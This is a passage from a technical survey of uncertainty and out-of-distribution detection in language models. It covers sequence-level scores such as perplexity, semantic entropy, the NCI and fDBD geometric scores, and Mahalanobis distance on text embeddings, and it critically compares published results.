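*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) compares energy values computed from the logits during decoding and treats discrepancies between them as signs of an error. The conference slides report that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the method's detection score from 68.7% to 73.2% on a Llama 3 model, while the score for ordinary logit confidence dropped to 54.6%. The method raised false alarms on punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are acceptable, so it has to locate the exact words of the answer before scoring them. An OOD detector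 that scored every token in a text would also have to deal with these positions.

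## From token scores to a score for a whole sequence

A language model produces a probability distribution for each token, but an operator has to accept or reject a whole summary, translation or answer. A detector must therefore combine the token scores into one number, and how it combines them determines which kinds of uncertainty it can detect.

### Sum, mean, minimum and entropy

Suppose the model gives the token it writes at position $t$ a probability $p_t$, so that the token costs $-\log p_t$. The simplest sequence scores are the sum, the mean and the largest of these costs:

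$$S_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t, \qquad S_{\text{min}} = -\log \min_t p_t.$$

The sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities grows with the length of the sequence, and their mean is the logarithm of perplexity. Their maximum depends only on the least probable token. A detector can also average the entropy at each position, which takes into account all the tokens the model could have written there.

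Averaging can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model writes "The patient should take 50 milligrams of it every day", where each of the ten words is one token. The model gives nine of them a probability of 0.95, with one alternative at 0.05. For the dose, it spreads its probability evenly over 50 numbers, so "50" gets 0.02. In a second ten-token sentence, every token has a probability of 0.6, with one alternative at 0.4.

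| Score | One doubtful token | Mild doubt throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of costs | 4.37 | 5.11 |
| Mean cost | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Mean entropy | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Every score except the lowest token probability ranks the sentence with the invented dose as more reliable. In a 100-token text where the other 99 tokens each have probability 0.95, the same low-probability dose would raise perplexity to only 1.09, compared with 1.05 if the dose also had probability 0.95.

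Averaging probabilities hides an unlikely token even more than averaging log-probabilities does. One token can lower the average probability of a ten-token text by at most 0.1, but it can lower the average log-probability without limit.

The minimum has the opposite weakness, because a harmless rare word or the start of a new sentence can determine the score for the whole text. If each token independently has a 1% chance of scoring below 0.02, the minimum falls below 0.02 in about 10% of ten-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* lists the minimum log-probability among the signals that recent detectors of false statements use, but warns that a model can continue a text confidently and still be wrong.

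Dividing by length is not always right either. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that long outputs are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers to questions about a passage vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are mostly a word or a short phrase.

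### Perplexity on unfamiliar articles and sentences

Ren and colleagues tested several of these scores on their BBC summariser, a fine-tuned version of a model called PEGASUS. They scored the summaries the model wrote, not the articles it received. For the energy score, they averaged the energy at each step. They also ran the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the perplexities, which takes ten times the computation. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing BBC articles from other texts:

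| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mean token probability | Mean energy | Ten-run perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.343 | 0.460 | 0.497 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.616 | 0.592 | 0.774 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.899 | 0.947 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.826 | 0.981 | 0.956 |

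Perplexity detected stories and conversations fairly well but did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model's summaries of these articles usually had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, although human raters judged them somewhat worse. Mean token probability performed worse than perplexity on all five datasets, as expected if averaging probabilities obscures more of the uncertainty.

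*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replicated the result on CNN and Daily Mail with a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on the same BBC data. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.417. An entropy score reached 0.598 on the same articles and beat perplexity on all four OOD datasets tested.

For translation, the two teams disagree. Both trained a Transformer of the same standard size on the same English–French data and treated these test sets as OOD:

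| Test set | Perplexity, Ren and colleagues | Perplexity, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.496 | 0.728 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.494 | 0.734 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| Information technology | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | Not tested |

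Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation better than summarisation because a source sentence has few acceptable translations. An article has many good summaries, so a summariser is uncertain even when the article is familiar. This plausibly explains their own results, but not why Ren and colleagues' translation model was more confident on subtitles than on familiar text. The earlier study trained its model for two million steps and the later one for 100,000, using different optimisers, but neither team tested whether this caused the difference in results. An operator cannot assume that perplexity will behave the same way in two models trained on the same data.

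A low AUROC does not always cause problems in practice. Ren and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic score on which higher is better. Legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and their translations scored 0.781, compared with 0.674 for held-out text from the training distribution, so accepting them was reasonable. But subtitles and texts on information technology scored only 0.552 and 0.588, and the model was both more confident and less accurate on them than usual.

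### Stock phrases and copied text

Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, and a model can write very predictable text about an input it has handled badly. For example, the BBC summariser sometimes returned "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles. The model may give the first word a low probability, but once it has written "All images are", the rest is almost certain. If the first of seven tokens has a probability of 0.1 and the other six have 0.99, the perplexity is 1.40. A specific and accurate summary with every token at 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.67, so it looks less reliable.

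Human raters gave two such summaries the lowest possible rating. One was about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police, and the other was about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Ren and colleagues report only a combined score for these summaries, so we can't tell from the examples how low the summaries' perplexity was.

Translation models can produce the same effect by copying their input. Training pairs contain names, numbers and sometimes whole sentences that are identical in both languages, so a model can learn to copy text that it cannot translate. Once it starts copying, each output token is the next input token. If an English–French model returns a German sentence unchanged with a probability of 0.98 per token, its perplexity is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. Copying might also explain some of the high confidence on information technology text, where a translator should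 leave many commands and file names as they are.

### How an early error changes later predictions

Each token probability is conditional on the tokens already written, including wrong ones. Suppose a summariser processes an article about a judge poorly because the style is unfamiliar. It gives "footballer" a probability of 0.40 and "judge" 0.35, and writes "The footballer has signed for a new club". The words after "footballer" are easy to predict from it. If the other seven tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of this false sentence is only 1.23.

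The high probability of "club" shows that the word fits a sentence about a footballer, not that the article mentions a club. A perplexity score averages the original uncertainty with seven confident predictions that depend on the mistake.

An early error can also help the detector. If the error produces a context unlike anything in the training data, later predictions may become less certain, which raises perplexity. But if the model starts to repeat itself, as Ren and colleagues observed in some poor summaries, perplexity will fall. Their experiments do not measure how much early errors contribute to perplexity's failures.

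### Selective generation

Rejecting every OOD input would discard some that the model handles well. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 5, and the average, divided by 5, was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for chat dialogues. An operator might accept the small loss of quality on CNN and Daily Mail articles. In selective generation, the system shows an output only when a score predicts that its quality will be good enough.

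Ren and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well different scores predict output quality. Ignoring ties, $\tau$ is the share of output pairs that a score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so 0 means no relationship. On BBC articles, perplexity had a $\tau$ of 0.256, which means it ranked about 63% of pairs correctly. On chat dialogues its $\tau$ was 0.068, so it barely predicted which summaries were good.

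They therefore combined perplexity with an OOD score, a relative Mahalanobis distance computed from the model's features for the output. The simplest combination adds percentile ranks:

$$\text{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \text{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \text{PR}_{\text{OOD}}.$$

Ranks put the two scores on the same scale. Suppose one summary is at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for the OOD score, and another is at the 60th and the 30th. Their sums are 115 and 90, so the system withholds the first summary before the second, even though its perplexity is lower. The team also fitted a linear regression to predict ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. These are the values of $\tau$ against human ratings:

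| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chat | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| OOD score | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

On the pooled data, each combination predicted quality better than either of its parts alone. The OOD score helped mainly by distinguishing the datasets on which the model writes poor summaries, since on BBC articles alone it had almost no relationship with quality. On Reddit and chat, adding perplexity seems to have made the OOD score a worse predictor. However, the columns for single datasets are based on only 100 summaries each, so chance alone would produce values of about 0.07 in either direction.

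As Ren and colleagues raised the share of outputs to be withheld, the system withheld the Reddit and chat summaries first. It kept almost all of the BBC and CNN summaries until that share passed 30%.

For translation, the sum of ranks raised $\tau$ from 0.286 to 0.361. COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations, reached 0.336. Perplexity was the better single score when the system withheld less than about 65% of translations, and the OOD score was better above that. This fits the summarisation results, in which perplexity was more useful on familiar inputs.

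Both combinations need some data from the operator. A percentile rank requires a list of earlier outputs for comparison, and a list drawn only from familiar inputs would give different ranks from the mixed list that Ren and colleagues used. The regression also needs reference summaries or translations. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random 10% of the mixed data, so its training data included examples from every dataset on which they tested it.

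### Semantic entropy

Token scores also count doubts about wording that do not matter to the reader. A model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has no doubt about the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group.
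3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $s$ to question $x$, then the probability of a group $c$ and the semantic entropy are

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x).$$

Suppose someone asks a model when people first landed on the Moon, and it can give four answers:

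| Answer | Probability | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1969" | 0.4 | 1969 | 0.9 |
| "In 1969" | 0.3 | 1969 | |
| "It was 1969" | 0.2 | 1969 | |
| "1968" | 0.1 | 1968 | 0.1 |

The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28. Three of them share one meaning, so the entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33. If the four answers had kept their probabilities but named four different years, both entropies would have been 1.28.

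To group the answers, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model trained to classify whether one statement follows from another. They put two answers in the same group if each followed from the other, given the question. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" implies that Paris is the capital of France, but the word alone does not. When the team checked 300 answers by hand, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

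Kuhn and colleagues' formula for estimating semantic entropy from samples, as printed, averages $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the distinct groups with equal weight. In the Moon example, this gives 1.20, because the unlikely year counts as much as the likely one. The definition of semantic entropy weights each group by its probability, which gives 0.33.

The main test sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of language models from 2022. Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's sampled answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when it answered wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. Semantic entropy also did better than ordinary entropy and than asking the model whether its answer was true.

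*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that it defines as arbitrary and incorrect outputs. If a model has learned a false date and gives it every time, the answer is wrong but not arbitrary, and semantic entropy will be low.

### Cost and later variants

Sampling takes most of the computation. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much as generating one, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the smaller model compares each pair in both directions, so grouping takes at most 90 runs. In practice it takes fewer, because a new answer only has to match one member of an existing group.

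The sampling temperature also matters. A low temperature produces accurate but similar answers, while a high one produces varied but less accurate answers. Detection worked best at 0.5. Even at a suitable temperature, ten samples will miss an answer with a probability of 5% about 60% of the time. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore generates answers that differ in meaning, and reports better results than earlier methods on several question-answering tasks.

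Other successors change how they measure similarity between answers, or what they add up within a group. *Semantic Energy*, for example, keeps the groups but uses raw logits. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) shows that many of these methods are closely related, since each rescales the probabilities of answers by clustering them, either into separate groups or by degrees of similarity.

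Measuring degrees of similarity would help when one answer is less precise than another. "1969" implies "the late 1960s", but the reverse is not true, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other puts them in different groups and counts the difference as uncertainty. A graded measure can treat them as partly the same.

Herbold and Lemmerich also point out that sampling answers to one prompt captures only part of the uncertainty. The user might have phrased the question differently, and a reader might interpret the answer in more than one way. A model that consistently gives the same answer to "What is the capital of Scotland?" may still respond differently to "capital scotland".

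### Doubt about the answer and novelty of the input

Semantic entropy is a measure of doubt about the answer, and this doubt does not reliably increase when the input is unfamiliar. All four combinations are possible:

| | Sampled answers agree | Sampled answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | "What is the capital of France?" | "Name a river in France." |
| Unfamiliar input | The same stock phrase every time | A different invented fact every time |

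If a model is asked to name a French river and gives four correct answers equally often, its semantic entropy is 1.39, higher than in the Moon example, even though the question is ordinary. If a summariser returns "All images are copyrighted" in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, however unusual the article. Sampling more answers would not help in either case.

Researchers describe this difference using two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the data, as when a question has several good answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or training data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* treats semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Ren and colleagues likewise associate perplexity with aleatoric uncertainty and distance from the training features with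 epistemic uncertainty, so they combine the two measures.

However, Herbold and Lemmerich note that the two kinds are not always easy to tell apart, and a model that lacks knowledge often does give conflicting answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as contradictory answers caused by the model not knowing enough. Semantic entropy can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs, but only those where the model's lack of knowledge makes its answers vary.

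This limits the use of semantic entropy as a safeguard. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it as a safety gate in clinical work, where it could flag a dose that changes from one sample to the next. But suppose a model fine-tuned on adult records receives a question about a small child and recommends the usual adult dose in every sample. The semantic entropy would be zero, so the gate would let the answer through.

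## Two geometric scores adapted to next-token prediction

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues adapt two scores for image classifiers, NCI and fDBD, to language models and test whether they can detect wrong answers. Both scores compare the model's feature vector with the weight vectors of the output head, whereas perplexity and semantic entropy use the probabilities of the text the model writes.

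### NCI and fDBD on images

NCI stands for "Neural Collapse Inspired". In a fully collapsed classifier, a training feature minus the overall mean of the training features points in the same direction as the weight vector of its class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, expected new ID features to come closer to this pattern than OOD features. If $\hat{c}$ is the class with the highest logit and $\mu$ is the mean training feature, the main part of their score is

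$$S_{\text{NCI}}(x) = \cos(w_{\hat{c}},\, h-\mu)\,\lVert w_{\hat{c}}\rVert = \frac{w_{\hat{c}}\cdot(h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}.$$

For images, the score also includes a small multiple of the feature's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), because OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin.

fDBD, the "fast Decision Boundary based Detector", measures how far a feature would have to move before the classifier changed its answer. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimate the distance to the region of another class $c$ as

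$$\tilde{D}(h,c) = \frac{f_{\hat{c}}-f_c}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c\rVert}.$$

This is the distance to the plane where the two logits are equal. It can be too short, because a third class may have the highest logit at that point, but it is exact for the nearest boundary. The score averages the distances over all $K-1$ other classes and divides by the feature's distance from the mean:

$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat{c}}\frac{\tilde{D}(h,c)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}.$$

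Features far from the mean tend to be far from every boundary, whether they are ID or OOD, and the division corrects for this. With an ImageNet classifier and textures as the OOD data, the division raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.921.

Both scores are higher for familiar inputs. Suppose three classes have weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), with no constants and a mean of zero:

| Feature | Logits | Maximum logit | NCI | fDBD |
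|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 2, −6) | 6 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| (6, 2) | (12, 4, −12) | 12 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| (3, 2.5) | (6, 5, −6) | 6 | 1.54 | 0.43 |

Doubling the feature doubles the maximum logit but leaves both geometric scores unchanged. The third feature has the same maximum logit as the first but lies closer to the second class, and both of its geometric scores are lower.

On images, the scores did well without leading everywhere. These are Liu and Qin's average AUROCs on the OpenOOD test sets:

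| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.898 | 0.816 |
| Energy score | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.826 |
| fDBD | 0.894 | 0.861 |
| NCI without the size term | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| NCI | 0.905 | 0.886 |

fDBD is slightly worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 here. In the paper that introduced it, with another ResNet-18 and a different set of OOD images, it had beaten MSP by 0.942 to 0.901.

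The two scores are attractive for language models because they take little compute and memory. They need only the output head and one mean vector, not a covariance matrix or a list of training features. Liu and colleagues still had to solve three problems before using them.

### Replacing the training mean

The first problem is estimating the mean $\mu$ from the training text. Developers often keep this text private, and even a public corpus is too large to run through the model again. A small sample may give a biased mean because the text is so varied.

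Liu and colleagues therefore compute a substitute from the output head alone. In a collapsed classifier, the mean sits at the centre of the class directions, where no class has an advantage. They look for the feature at which the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary $V$ are as nearly equal as possible:

$$h_\star = \arg\min_h \sum_{v\in V}\big(f_v(h)-\bar{f}(h)\big)^2 = -(W^\top P W)^{+}W^\top P\,b.$$

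Here $\bar{f}$ is the average logit, $W$ holds the weight vectors, $b$ holds the constants, and $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the average. ViM computes its shifted origin in nearly the same way, but without subtracting the average.

In many language models this formula has a trivial answer. The output head of Llama-3.2-3B, the three-billion-parameter model in most of the experiments, has no constants. At $h = 0$ every logit is then zero, so their variance is zero too, and $h_\star$ is the origin. NCI becomes

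$$S_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat{c}}\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{f_{\max}}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

the maximum logit divided by the length of the feature.

Dividing by the feature's length may change little. Current models typically use RMSNorm or a similar step before the output head (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*). Like the layer normalisation described earlier, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, then multiplies each component by a learned factor. If all the factors were equal, every feature would have the same length, and NCI would rank inputs exactly as the maximum logit does. Unequal factors make the length depend on direction. With factors of 2 and 1, for example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) start with equal lengths but end with lengths of 2.24 and 2.83.

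NCI in a language model is therefore closely related to the maximum logit used on images. Liu and colleagues do not include the maximum logit among their baselines, so their results cannot show how much dividing by length contributes.

They tested the substitute on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. NCI separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.661 when it used the origin and 0.628 when it used a mean estimated from CSQA training questions, compared with 0.632 for perplexity. The two versions of NCI would have given the same result if the mean of these features were at the origin, so the substitute's advantage in this test doesn't come from recovering the mean. This differs from image classifiers, where Liu and Qin had stressed the importance of subtracting the mean.

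Given Wu and Papyan's doubts about alignment in language models, the case for NCI there has to rest on its results.

### Limiting the vocabulary

The second problem is the number of tokens. The conference slides by Liu and colleagues contrast roughly 1,000 labels in ImageNet with 128,256 tokens in Llama-3.2-3B. NCI uses only the winning token, but fDBD averages over all the others, and most of them are irrelevant at any given step. Liu and colleagues suspected that these distant tokens would dilute the signal from the few plausible alternatives. They therefore average only over the $k$ tokens with the highest logits after the winner:

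$$S^{k}_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}\frac{\tilde{D}(h,c)}{\lVert h-h_\star\rVert}.$$

These are the AUROCs on CSQA:

| Tokens in the average | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6864 |
| 10 | 0.6876 |
| 100 | 0.6918 |
| 1,000 | 0.6924 |
| 10,000 | 0.6887 |
| 100,000 | 0.6826 |
| All | 0.6815 |

The effect is very small. Adding about 127,000 mostly irrelevant tokens to the best setting lowers the AUROC by 0.011, and every setting beats perplexity by about 0.05 or more. With 1,221 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.015 to 0.02. The difference between two settings is less uncertain because both score the same answers, but the paper gives no interval for it. For the Qwen-2.5-7B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the whole vocabulary worked best on the validation data.

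A long tail does less harm to fDBD than to MSP or the energy score because fDBD contains no exponentials. If all weight vectors were equally far apart, averaging over the whole vocabulary would give a multiple of

$$\frac{f_{\max}-\bar{f}}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The tail then matters only through the average logit $\bar{f}$, where small random changes to thousands of tokens' logits largely cancel. The numerator is essentially the average gap between the top logit and the others, which also underlies LogitGap and high-temperature ODIN. Full-vocabulary fDBD is therefore similar to NCI, except that it subtracts $\bar{f}$.

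The average gap over the full vocabulary barely changes when the runner-up gets close to the top token. Suppose the top logit is 20, the runner-up is at 15 or 19, and all other tokens are at 0. The average gap is about 20 in both cases, while the gap to the runner-up shrinks from 5 to 1. Yet on CSQA, using only the runner-up gave nearly the same AUROC as using the full vocabulary. The height of the top logit and its lead over the next token seem about equally informative there.

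Liu and Qin found the opposite in image classifiers. Detection improved as they included more classes, and using all of them worked best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Limiting $k$ also reduces computation. For ImageNet, an operator can compute and store the distance between every pair of weight vectors in advance, which is about half a million numbers. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has 8.2 billion pairs, and storing their distances would take about 33 GB at four bytes each. With $k = 1{,}000$, the detector can instead compute the distances it needs at each step.

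### Averaging over randomly decoded text

The third problem is that both scores describe the token with the highest logit, but sampled decoding sometimes picks another. Liu and colleagues average the scores over all steps of the answer and expect any mismatch to be brief. They argue that if the model samples an unlikely token, the following steps should soon become uncertain as well.

They tested this on CSQA with five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures, using the full vocabulary for fDBD. These are the average AUROCs:

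| Temperature | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.635 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.660 | 0.682 |
| 0.8 | 0.635 | 0.675 | 0.691 |
| 1.0 | 0.627 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Neither score deteriorates at higher temperatures. A variant of NCI that uses the sampled token instead of the most probable one gave almost the same results, with 0.677 at a temperature of 1. The scores therefore tolerate sampling, but these results don't show that the "catching up" happens, because the two variants would also agree if the sampled token were the most probable one at nearly every step. Testing the explanation would require following the scores over the steps after an unlikely token.

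Averaging can also hide a single doubtful token, as it does with perplexity.

### Results on reasoning questions

The main experiments used CSQA, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The models reasoned in writing before giving an answer, with greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues compared their scores with ten baselines. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers:

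| Score | Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Best of the ten baselines | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
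| fDBD, all tokens | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| fDBD, chosen $k$ | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD with a chosen $k$ beat perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11. Its lead over the best baseline was smaller, between 0.01 and 0.045, but the best baseline differed from column to column and an operator could not have known which one to pick. AQuA has only 254 questions, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 there may be due to chance.

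Some of the baselines were weak. Semantic entropy used three sampled answers per question, while Kuhn and colleagues had used ten in their main test. Liu and colleagues did vary the number of samples for another consistency method, SelfCheckGPT, and found no real gain on AQuA from using ten. They argue that sampled answers are hard to compare when many lines of reasoning are valid. But the baselines don't include the much simpler check of counting how often the samples end in the same letter or number.

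The comparison with maximum softmax probability (MSP) is also uninformative. On Qwen-2.5-7B, MSP had AUROCs of 0.499, 0.500 and 0.508, which suggests that nearly all answers received the same score. Under greedy decoding, an average of each token's top probability should perform about as well as perplexity, but perplexity did far better.

The results held up reasonably well on other models of up to 32 billion parameters. On Qwen-3-32B, fDBD beat perplexity on all three datasets. On GSM8K, fDBD scored 0.806 and perplexity 0.769, but NCI was slightly worse than both at 0.758. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, NCI scored 0.682 and perplexity 0.638. Another language model judged which TruthfulQA answers were correct.

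Both scores add almost nothing to the running time. Llama-3.2-3B took 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD at $k = 1{,}000$.

The advantage can shrink on short answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers often consist of a few tokens, but do not identify the cause. One possible reason is that a two-token answer provides only two readings to average, so noise at a single step affects the result more than it would over a page of reasoning.

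There seems to be no independent replication so far. The steering paper by Liu, Hou and colleagues, which has the same lead author, reuses NCI to adjust the model's activations. At each step, the method slightly changes the activations in some late layers in the direction that raises the square of the score. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 50.9% to 54.1% on CSQA and from 34.2% to 36.2% on GSM8K. On AQuA the gain was four questions out of 254. The team tuned the strength of the change separately for each dataset. These gains are indirect evidence that the score is related to correctness, but they don't confirm the detection results.

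### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as any incorrect answer, and they draw all the questions in each test from one dataset. Their AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and none of their experiments compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. They have transferred two OOD scores to language models, but they use them to detect errors rather than shifted inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate tasks in 2016.

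When an image classifier gives a known label to an image from an unknown class, Liu and colleagues describe the error as the classifier's version of a hallucination. They argue that both tasks come down to measuring the model's uncertainty. The analogy is imperfect because the right label for the unknown image is missing from the classifier's list, while the right answer to a multiple-choice question is always in the language model's vocabulary.

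Image experiments show why an OOD score might find errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested several OOD scores with CIFAR-10 as ID. All of them separated OOD images from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images much better than from misclassified ones. Misclassified images evidently score more like OOD images than correctly classified images do.

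Even a perfect error detector can be poor at finding shifted inputs. Suppose a model answers 70% of familiar questions and 60% of unfamiliar ones correctly, and a detector flags every wrong answer and nothing else. Its AUROC for telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones is only 0.55.

The best score also changes with the task, as it did in the rankings by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), MSP was the best of the tested scores at finding misclassified images but not at detecting OOD images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports that no method it evaluated beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, and that those baselines were at or near the top on every kind of shift except new classes.

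Even when used to detect errors, NCI and fDBD measure only how decisively the model prefers a token. When several next words are reasonable, as after "the cat sat on the" in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), a good model's feature should lie close to several boundaries, so fDBD is low even though nothing is wrong. The opposite problem, a high score for a false answer, is harder to fix. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn" hallucinations, which are false but do not change under small perturbations. fDBD estimates how large a perturbation is needed to change the token, so it would probably be high for these hallucinations.

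A researcher could easily set up a direct test of the missing task for a specialised model by computing both scores for the BBC summariser's output on BBC articles and on chat dialogues, as Ren and colleagues did with perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues keep this original task but reject the premise that image methods need only modest changes. They argue that an autoregressive model has no explicit classification head, so detecting unfamiliar text requires methods designed for language. The output head does classify at every step, which weakens their argument, but it classifies only the next token, not the input as a whole.

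## Distance scores on sequence embeddings

A detector can evaluate a whole text with the distance scores used on images, which need only a feature vector and a set of familiar examples. An image classifier computes one feature vector per image, but a language model computes one per token at every layer, so a 400-token article produces 12,800 vectors in a 32-layer model. The detector has to reduce these to a single vector, called an embedding of the text, before it can measure a distance.

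### From many token vectors to one

Mean pooling averages the token vectors of one layer, usually the last. Ren and colleagues used it on their summariser and translation model, which each have an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. They averaged the encoder's vectors to get an input embedding and the decoder's vectors to get an output embedding.

The input embedding is ready before the model generates any text, so a detector that uses it can save a lot of computation. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues on a batch of 32 texts, the summariser's encoder took 28 milliseconds, a Mahalanobis detector added 0.5 milliseconds, and generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

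Many large language models have only a decoder, in which each token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Liu and colleagues used this vector as the embedding in their study of LLaMA models. They caution that such vectors are specialised for predicting the next token, which could affect OOD detection. Smaller encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa add a special token to each text, and researchers usually use its vector as the embedding.

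### Mahalanobis distance without classes

An image detector stores one mean per class, but news articles come without class labels. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted a single Gaussian to the embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and scored a new article by its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's mean. They fitted a second Gaussian to the embeddings of the human-written reference summaries and used it to score the model's output.

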